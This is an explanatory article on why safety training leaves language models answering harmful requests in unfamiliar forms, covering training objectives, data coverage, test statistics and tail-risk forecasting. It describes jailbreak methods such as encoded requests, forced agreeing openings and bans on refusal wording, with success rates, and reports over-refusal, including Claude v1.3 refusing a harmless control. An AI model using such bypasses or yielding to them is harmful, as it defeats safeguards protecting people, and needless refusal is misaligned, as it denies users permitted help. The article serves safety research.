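# Why safety training alone leaves language models producing unsafe outputs on unfamiliar inputs

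## How safety training works and what it is meant to do

A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Safety training is a late stage of training, in which a developer adjusts the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests or answers them without giving dangerous help.

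Safety training works well on requests that resemble its examples, but less reliably on requests that seek the same help in a form the examples did not include. Understanding where this difference could come from requires knowing what feedback the model gets at each stage of training, and on which inputs.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of why safety training fails, uses a mild request as its running example: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, refused to answer when a user asked this plainly.

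### Pretraining and example answers

Training begins with pretraining on a very large and varied body of text, much of it from the web. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, several programming languages and a fair amount about specialist subjects such as metal-cutting tools.

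None of this feedback concerns harm. If the text includes a forum post on taking down signposts, the algorithm rewards the model for predicting that post just as it would for predicting a recipe. A model with only pretraining might continue the stop-sign question with a list of tools or with more similar questions, since both follow such questions on the web.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave what became the standard account of the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only learned to predict text, to produce InstructGPT, which was meant to follow instructions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly. Developers have since used the same procedure to teach models to refuse requests.

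They first had a team of 40 contractors write example answers, and trained the model to reproduce them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, appears in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on software for this kind of training, as

loss(φ) = −Σᵢ log p_φ(xᵢ | inst, x_<ᵢ)

Here φ stands for the weights, inst for the user's instruction, xᵢ for the i-th token of the example answer and x_<ᵢ for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives the example answer a higher probability.

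For the stop-sign question, a contractor might write that removing a stop sign is a crime and can cause a collision, and that the local roads department deals with damaged signs. Training makes each token of that answer more probable after that question. Because probabilities must add up to one, other answers become less probable, including the list of tools, although nobody has yet marked that list as bad. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so adjusting them for this question also changes its behaviour on others. The developer relies on this because nobody could write an example for every way of asking about every road sign.

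### Preference judgements and the reward model

In the second stage, the model produces several answers to a prompt and contractors rank them. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. A higher number means the contractors would probably like the response better.

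The usual way to train a reward model is to show it pairs. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the response that the contractor preferred, y_l for the other one and r for the score. The loss on the pair is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the refusal a score of 1.5 and the list of tools −0.5. The gap is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the reward model in effect predicts an 88% chance that a contractor would prefer the refusal. If the contractor did prefer it, training widens the gap a little further. At this point only the reward model's weights change. The language model itself has learned nothing new about stop signs.

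A model can make the judgements instead of people. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write explicit principles and have a model use them to criticise responses. This makes feedback cheaper, so developers can collect more of it, but someone still has to choose the prompts.

### Reinforcement learning and its objective

The third stage trains the language model again. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. If the model answers the stop-sign question with a list of tools, the score is low and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make that list less likely. This is the first time the language model gets direct feedback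 against the unsafe answer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, without human labels.

What the algorithm tries to maximise is usually

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π (for "policy") stands for the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each response y given a prompt x. E denotes an average, here of the scores r(x, y) for the model's responses to prompts in the training set. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning.

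KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the frozen one. For a given prompt, it is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the new model. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the frozen model. The number λ, which many papers call β, sets how heavily the divergence counts against the reward.

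The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model trained to maximise the score without this constraint can produce responses that score highly but don't help anyone, a failure known as over-optimisation. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly uses a penalty to keep the new model from diverging too far from the fine-tuned one.

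An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the reference model answers the stop-sign question with a list of tools 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward r is 0 for the list and 1 for the refusal. If training could set the probabilities for this one prompt freely, the best choice would be to multiply each old probability by exp(r/λ) and rescale so that they add up to one. With λ = 1, the refusal rate rises only to 23%. With λ = 0.25 it reaches 86%, and with λ = 0.1 about 99.96%. A weaker penalty makes refusal more likely, but the list of tools keeps some probability for any λ above zero.

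A real network cannot set probabilities separately for each prompt, and this matters more than the choice of λ. Training maximises an average over the training prompts, so the model's behaviour on any other prompt has no effect on that average. Its behaviour there depends on how the adjustments made for the training prompts carry over.

Behaviors learned in fine-tuning can carry over to inputs that were rare in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. This evidence is about following instructions and does not settle whether refusals carry over as far.

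Some developers use Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, and *InstructionCP* (2024) reviews it briefly. It still depends on a finite set of prompts.

### What counts as success and failure

Safety training aims to produce both refusals, in which the model declines to help, and safe partial answers, in which it gives only the harmless part of what the user might want, such as whom to call about a damaged stop sign. A developer who wants the model to be useful will often prefer a safe partial answer.

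The opposite error is over-refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how road crews remove old stop signs. Reducing one error can increase the other. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Both errors can also decrease together, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

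An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those used in the training stage under discussion. For example, a sentence in an obscure dialect may resemble text from pretraining but still lie outside the distribution of safety training.

Developers use red-teaming to find inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. People or programs deliberately try to make a model's safeguards fail, and developers can add what they find to the next round of training. Wei and colleagues took half of the 32 harmful prompts in their main test set from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and adapted the other half from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers already knew about these requests.

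A jailbreak is an input that someone has altered so that the model gives a response its safeguards are meant to prevent. Wei and colleagues distinguish the original prompt P, which asks for something restricted, from the modified prompt P′, which the attacker submits in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P. In their experiments, the attacker had only a chat window and could not see the model's weights or training data. They classified each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer to P, or unclear, for instance because the model had misunderstood P′.

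The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the restricted response, and it depends on who judges the responses and by what standard. Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for accuracy, so they counted an attack as successful if it overcame the model's refusal, even if the answer would have been of no practical use. Refusal rates also need careful interpretation. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is probably an upper limit on the share of successful attacks, since a response that is not a refusal may still be useless to the attacker.

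### Behaviour in the weights and controls beside the model

Training has stored the behaviour described so far in the model's weights. The same computation that produces a refusal of this kind would otherwise have produced the list of tools. Every copy of the model has this behaviour, and changing it takes more training.

An inference-time control acts while the model is in use and does not change its weights. One kind is a filter on user inputs or model outputs, often a safety classifier, which is a separate model that judges whether text is harmful. Another is a system prompt, a set of instructions the operator places before the user's message. Operators can change these controls without retraining the model and can apply different ones to different customers.

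According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 replies if the request concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 replies if it concerns biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A user who sees a safe reply from Fable therefore cannot tell from the reply alone how the underlying model would have responded.

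The same ambiguity affects published test results. Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Only the second condition comes close to measuring the effect of safety training alone.

### The question that safety training leaves open

Safety training usually stops current models from giving dangerous help to someone who plainly asks for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single-message requests that broke the company's rules, and declined only 0.06% of harmless requests. Its one weak area was illegal and controlled substances, where it gave harmful responses more than a quarter of the time.

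Safety training can fail when a request's wording changes but its meaning does not. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the task-relevant meaning of an input, z, from its surface form, n. Let S be an unsafe request and τ(S) the same request in a different form, so that z(τ(S)) = z(S). A model whose safety behaviour depended only on meaning would respond to both in nearly the same way. The puzzle is why a model that declines S, after feedback on similar requests, answers some τ(S) that it never saw in safety training. The model can evidently work out what τ(S) asks for, since otherwise its answer would be irrelevant and harmless.

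In a small experiment, they fine-tuned openly available models on 2,500 plainly unsafe requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks among them, and then tested the models on jailbreaks. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 7 billion weights, the rate of flagged responses fell from 59.39% to 37.79% on one test set, Strata-Sword, but stayed at 83% on another, WildJailbreak. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, went from 82% to 74% on WildJailbreak. Commercial developers train on far more than 5,000 examples, so these rates are a poor guide to how often their products fail. But the same training helped against some disguises and not others, which Wei and colleagues would attribute either to a conflict between refusing and the model's other training goals or to the model's abilities extending to inputs that its refusals don't cover.

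## How much of the input space safety feedback covers

Developers who publish their training recipes report using between about 4,000 and 135,000 safety examples at the supervised stage, so the 5,000 in Wang and colleagues' experiment were fewer than most but still realistic. Even 135,000 examples cover a tiny part of what people can type, and the model has to generalise to the rest. This limits both what safety training can enforce directly and what developers can learn from a test that finds no failures.

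### Safety examples in documented recipes

The InstructGPT datasets covered all kinds of requests, not only dangerous ones. About 80% of the prompts that contractors ranked answers to, and all of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, came from customers of OpenAI's API, so the selection reflected what early customers happened to ask. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues counted every pair of answers as a comparison, giving roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The extra comparisons gave the reward model more information about the same prompts without adding new ones.

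A year later, Meta's developers collected annotations specifically for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), human raters then checked the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, some single messages and some longer conversations.

The Allen Institute for AI released the training data for its Olmo 3 family of models, which makes it possible to examine the safety data more closely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of safety prompts (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) and the number of prompts from each. The table gives the totals for the Instruct model, which answers directly, and the Think model, which reasons step by step before answering.

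| Model and stage | All prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, example answers | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference pairs | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | none listed | – |
| Think (7 billion weights), example answers | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Think, preference pairs | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | none listed | – |

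The reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Some of the chat prompts may be dangerous requests, but the recipe has no separate set of them. During reinforcement learning, the smaller Instruct model's score on the developers' own safety tests fell from 89.9 to 87.6, while the 32-billion-weight version's score rose from 88.9 to 89.5.

Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If a safety example averaged 500 tokens, including prompt and answer, the 110,295 examples would total about 55 million tokens, or roughly one for every 107,000 pretraining tokens.

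NVIDIA's recent recipes also use far less safety data than other training data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a pretraining corpus of 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Super's safety set had 45,000 examples. For Ultra, NVIDIA cut pretraining to 20 trillion tokens and enlarged the safety set to about 135,000 examples by translating the English ones into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. About 15,000 examples per language remained after the developers discarded translations that strayed too far from the original meaning. The added examples therefore repeat existing requests in six more languages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a recipe with only about 4,000 safety examples, compared with 822,000 for conversational tool use.

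### The number of possible inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different strings of exactly 20 tokens, because any token can appear in any position. A set of 100,000 examples covers one part in 10⁹⁵ of these strings, and a set a million times larger would cover one part in 10⁸⁹. Many models accept inputs thousands of times longer than 20 tokens.

This comparison greatly overstates the problem, because nearly all of those strings are meaningless and ask for nothing dangerous. If only ten tokens at each position would continue the text sensibly, the count drops from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰. That still leaves about a million billion strings for every example. But a model doesn't need an example of each one, since training on the plain stop-sign question also changes its answers to ordinary rewordings.

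Coverage therefore depends on which kinds of input the examples represent. Sorting requests into 50 subjects, 40 languages, 10 formats and 5 conversation lengths would give 100,000 combinations, about as many as Olmo 3 Instruct has supervised safety examples. Real datasets don't spread evenly over such combinations. The safety examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, cover only seven of the languages. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English and German may also refuse it in Dutch without any Dutch examples, but the developer has to test the model in Dutch to find out.

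The same kind of input can be familiar to one model and new to another. Wang and colleagues used WildJailbreak as an unfamiliar test set, but about 50,000 of the supervised examples for Olmo 3 Instruct came from it.

### Averages and worst cases

To see what averaging over the training prompts means for rare inputs, sort the prompts into kinds. Let w_k be the share of training prompts that belong to kind k, and L_k the average loss on them. The quantity that training tries to make small is then

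L = Σ_k w_k L_k

An improvement in L_k lowers the average loss only in proportion to w_k. Suppose that 20 of the 2.15 million supervised prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct are dangerous requests in some unusual format, and that the loss is the failure rate. If the model goes from failing on all 20 to failing on none, the average loss falls by about 0.001 percentage points. Reducing the failure rate on all the other prompts from 1% to 0.999% would lower it by the same amount.

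In practice, a large network can often fit the rare examples too. Fitting them may barely worsen its performance on other inputs, and the actual loss is high whenever the model gives an example answer a very low probability. A small weight therefore weakens the training signal without removing it. When a kind of input has no examples, w_k is zero, and the model will refuse only if what it learned from other training carries over.

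A guarantee of safety would have to limit the largest L_k rather than the weighted average. A model that fails on 0.001% of prompts overall might fail every time on one rare kind. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes highly undesirable outputs on rare inputs to this averaging. The average is a fair guide for ordinary users, since their requests are mostly similar. But an attacker can look for the worst kind of input and send only that, and red-teamers will find it only if they think to try it.

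### What a clean test proves

Testing has a related limit. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts independently from some distribution and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

When a model passes 10,000 randomly sampled tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such test sets would include at least one failure. For n tests without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n.

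At 100 million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 30,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests without a failure wouldn't be enough to show it. The developer would need about 300 million such tests, three times the daily traffic, to lower the upper bound to one expected failure a day. A perfect score on 2,000 independent prompts, about the number in Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 2, would give an upper bound of 0.15%.

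The bound applies only to the distribution from which the developer drew the prompts. Clean results on 10,000 English prompts put no limit on the failure rate in Welsh. Even within the tested distribution, a random sample can miss rare inputs. If one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual format, a sample of 10,000 will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. The model could fail on that format every time and still usually pass the test. In 100 million requests, the format would appear about 1,000 times, and an attacker who knew about it could use it in every message.

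### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one attempt and dangerous help on the next. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment as pushing undesirable responses towards the tails of the output distribution, where testers rarely see them but a large deployment will still produce them.

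If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.0003, this comes to 3% after 100 attempts, 26% after 1,000 and 95% after 10,000.

The formula requires the attempts to be independent and p to be the same for each. This is true when someone sends an identical prompt to the same model in a new conversation each time, with the same sampling settings. It can be badly wrong when p is an average over different prompts. An average failure rate of 0.03% could mean that every prompt fails 0.03% of the time, or that 3 prompts in 10,000 always fail and the rest never do. In the second case, choosing one prompt at random and sending it 10,000 times has only a 0.03% chance of producing a failure.

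Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 plainly harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small open models. For each question, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

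For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the smaller of the Instruct models described above, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 0.3% (a single question) with one answer per question to 17.9% with 10,000. For Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both started at 1.6% but reached 74.0% and 63.9%, a difference that one answer per question would not have shown. Many questions that a model refuses evidently still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. However, Olmo gave no harmful answers to more than four-fifths of the questions, even after 10,000 attempts at each.

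Angell and colleagues used another model to judge the answers, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer because of these errors alone. The figure for Olmo was 17.9%, so the judge made this mistake on at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, assuming the mistakes were spread evenly. It may have made them more often on the other models' answers.

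### Forecasting failures from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used differences in prompts' elicitation probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A test with one answer per prompt would usually record a pass whether this probability was 0.0001 or 0.1, and so would not show that the second prompt is far more likely to cause a failure.

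If a deployment receives n prompts and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i elicits a failure. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Forecasting the risk requires estimating those highest probabilities for a larger set of prompts than the one tested.

Jones and colleagues relied on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b. The score that one prompt in n exceeds therefore satisfies

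log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to larger n. The negative log of the probability, −log p, therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when prompts become ten times rarer, so the method predicts 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly find no harmful answers. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt would get the harmful answer about one time in ten.

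The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had fine-tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tried these prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes far less computing than sampling thousands of answers.

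When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false reassurance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way of grading such estimates that can penalise those that are too low more heavily than those that are too high.

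In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75% of the time. The researchers also applied the method to behaviour that no attacker had requested, by varying the system prompt and asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average.

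Angell and colleagues' study is a follow-up that removes the need for a fixed harmful sentence. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, and sampled answers from that version. They then estimated the original model's probability of a harmful answer as

(1/k) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · h(yᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p is the probability of answer yᵢ to prompt x under the original model, q is its probability under the unsafe version, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, while direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access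 to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

They also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Some rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. Testing one wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings.

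Angell and colleagues used 30% of these 7,725 rewordings as a test set and accurately predicted the chance of a very risky prompt among the remaining 70%. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment would be, because the remaining set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set and the random split would have put rewordings of the same questions in both.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated further, but never beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test. Their forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. They hope that past use will be representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier traffic or small trial releases, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Earlier traffic contains no examples of a disguise invented after release, so the elicitation probabilities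 measured on it put no upper limit on how often that disguise will work.

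## Why refusals carry over less widely than abilities

A disguise invented after a model's release can work only if the model understands the disguised request and still doesn't refuse it. Models learn to understand requests mostly in pretraining and to refuse them mostly in safety training. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why understanding so often carries over to more inputs than refusal does, and researchers still use their terms. In mismatched generalisation, a model's abilities carry over to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Competing objectives arise when following instructions or continuing text fluently conflicts with refusing.

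### Mismatched generalisation

Besides prose in the major languages, pretraining text includes languages with little written material, computer code, data files and the encodings programs use to send files as strings of letters and digits. To predict the next token in such material, a large model has to learn how each form works, so it becomes able to read forms that nobody set out to teach it. Fine-tuning on instructions then trains the model to follow requests in general, including requests very different from the fine-tuning examples, as happened with InstructGPT.

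Safety examples come in far fewer forms than the examples that teach a model its abilities. Suppose someone uses a computer encoding to ask which tools they need to cut down a stop sign. The model can decode the question and has a general habit of answering questions, but it learned to refuse this one from examples in plain text. If the refusal depends on features that the encoded version lacks, the model will list the tools as it would have before safety training.

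The rate of harmful answers therefore depends on two probabilities. Let c be the probability that the model understands a request in a given form, and r the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The probability of a harmful answer is then roughly

h = c(1 − r)

In an invented example, c is 1 and r is 0.98 for plain English, so h is 2%. For a form that the model reads well but that safety training missed, c is 0.9 and r is 0.5, so h is 45%. For a form that the model can barely read, c is 0.05, so h cannot exceed 5% even if the model never refuses. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore result from either good refusals or poor comprehension. To tell them apart, a tester also has to measure how well the model handles harmless tasks in the same form.

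Wei and colleagues listed many ways of changing a request that could produce such a mismatch. Some disguise the request by altering its characters, replacing or splitting its sensitive words, or translating it. Others leave it readable but put it in an unusual setting, such as among many unrelated requests, or ask for the answer in an unusual format.

### Competing objectives

A model can also fail on a plainly worded request that closely resembles its safety examples. Training teaches it to predict text, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Most prompts don't bring these into conflict, but an attacker can do so by adding a harmless-looking instruction that makes a refusal awkward to write.

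One such instruction asks the model to begin its response with words that signal agreement. On its own, this is a harmless request about style, and fine-tuning has taught the model to follow such requests. Once the response opens with agreement, pretraining also makes a refusal unlikely, because in ordinary text an offer of help is usually followed by the help itself.

Language models generate text in order, so the probability of a harmful answer that starts with such an opening is

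P(opening) × P(harmful continuation | opening)

Suppose that without the added instruction, the model would open this way in 1% of its responses, and 90% of those would continue with the harmful content. Then 0.9% of all responses would open this way and contain the harmful content. If the instruction raises the chance of the opening to 50%, that share rises to 45%, even though the model is no more likely than before to continue from the opening. This example fits later evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first words of a response.

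Some instructions rule out the wording that refusals normally use. The model is then less likely to start with a usual refusal phrase, so it becomes more likely to start answering.

Wei and colleagues traced this kind of failure to the training objective. One version of InstructGPT's objective penalizes moving away from the earlier model and rewards predicting pretraining text accurately. Safety therefore competes with other goals even during safety training. This makes some conflict likely but doesn't determine how large it will be. With a small enough penalty, or enough training on prompts where the goals conflict, the model could refuse unsafe requests nearly every time.

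### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 30 versions of each request, including an unaltered control. They set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, so successes did not come from sampling repeatedly until a rare answer appeared.

The researchers began with 32 curated requests from the developers' own red-teaming. They then tried the three most effective methods on 317 more requests written by GPT-4, keeping only those that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. They did not look at this second set until they had finished collecting data, which let them check whether the methods also worked on requests that had not been used to design them.

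When the researchers sent the 32 requests unchanged, GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 answered none. The most effective method for each model combined several kinds of change, and got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests and Claude to answer 84%. On the 317 held-out requests, the best rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude, so the methods also worked well on new requests.

The paper's best-known figures are higher because they count a request as answered if any of the methods worked. By this measure, all three models answered every curated request. On the held-out set, which was tested with only three methods, GPT-4 answered 96% of requests and Claude v1.3 answered 99%. These figures reflect an attacker who keeps switching methods until one works, so they give little indication of how often a single attempt would work.

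To check their explanations, the researchers changed one part of a method at a time. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests when told to open with agreement, and 2 when told to open with a neutral greeting instead. With so few requests, this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 answered 8 requests when given rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals, and none when the researchers reversed the rules. The second difference is stronger evidence that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

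In the test of encoded text, GPT-4 answered 11 requests when the researchers encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer, but just 3 when they encoded only the request and 2 when they only asked for an encoded answer. So unfamiliar input alone explained only a small part of the effect. Wei and colleagues suggested that the words the model has already written help determine whether it refuses, and that encoding the answer interferes with this. If so, the two kinds of failure overlap, and many successful methods will draw on both.

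Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The model answered none of the harmful requests under any of the role-play methods, but other methods still worked on it. It also refused a harmless control request under the role-play methods, so the training had caused some over-refusal.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models, so the success rates no longer apply to products people use. The explanations could still be right, but these experiments could not fully confirm them. Mismatched generalisation is a claim about which inputs safety training left out, but Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data and could only infer that it lacked encoded requests.

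### Teaching models a new written form

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, avoided this difficulty by teaching models an artificial way of writing that substitutes letters by a fixed rule. The rule was reversible, so no information was lost, and simple enough that a model that knew it needed little reasoning to read the text. Before any teaching, Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored zero on ordinary tests rewritten this way. It also gave no harmful answers, as one would expect if it couldn't read the requests.

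The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmless material in the new form and compared two changes:

U_t − U_o and A_t − A_o

U is the score on harmless tasks, A is the rate of harmful answers, and the subscripts mark the transformed and original versions of the same prompts. If refusals carried over as well as abilities, both differences would stay near zero.

Llama3-8B's abilities carried over to the new form, but its refusals carried over less well. It scored 41.7% on general knowledge in the new form and 42.3% in plain text, 72.7% and 69.7% on science questions, and 64.3% and 67.0% on mathematics. Its rate of harmful answers, however, was 40.3% in the new form and only 1.7% in plain text. Fine-tuning on harmless data might have weakened the model's refusals in general, but the low plain-text rate indicates that it evidently hadn't.

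Li and colleagues came closer to identifying the cause in two further experiments. In one, they added refusals to the fine-tuning data, either in plain text or in the new form. In the other, they had the model restate each request in plain text before responding.

| Llama3-8B after learning the new form | Harmful answers, plain text | Harmful answers, new form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples only | 1.7% | 40.3% |
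| With added refusals in plain text | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| With added refusals in the new form | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmless examples only, request restated first | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Adding more plain-text refusals to the safety training made almost no difference, while adding the same refusals in the new form removed most of the problem. Restating the request in a familiar form also helped a great deal, without any additional safety training. The model had evidently kept its ability to refuse these requests but did not use it reliably when they appeared in the new form. This is good evidence for mismatched generalisation in a small model. One difference from the case Wei and colleagues described is that this model learned to read the new form after safety training, not during pretraining.

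Comparing exam questions with harmful requests may be unfair, since an exam question has one correct answer while a harmful request leaves more room for a loose response. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 100 harmful requests, with a similar subject, length and structure. Across four models, the new form lowered the rate of successful answers to the harmless versions by only 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate of harmful answers by 51 to 64 points.

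Refusals failing to carry over explains only part of those larger increases. About a tenth of the fine-tuning data for these models consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers in the new form, so the models had partly learned to comply. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for example, rose from 13.3% in plain text to 74.3% in the new form. For Llama3-8B, adding the harmful examples raised the rate in the new form from 40.3% to 67.7%. The 40.3% figure is the better estimate of how far refusals fail to carry over without harmful training examples.

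The researchers also damaged the rewritten text to make it harder to read. The formula h = c(1 − r) implies that harmful answers should become rarer as comprehension falls, and this happened when they deleted characters. With 5% of characters deleted, a version of Llama3-8B that had seen some harmful examples scored 62.0% on mathematics and gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time. With 40% deleted, it scored 1.3% on mathematics and gave harmful answers 0.7% of the time.

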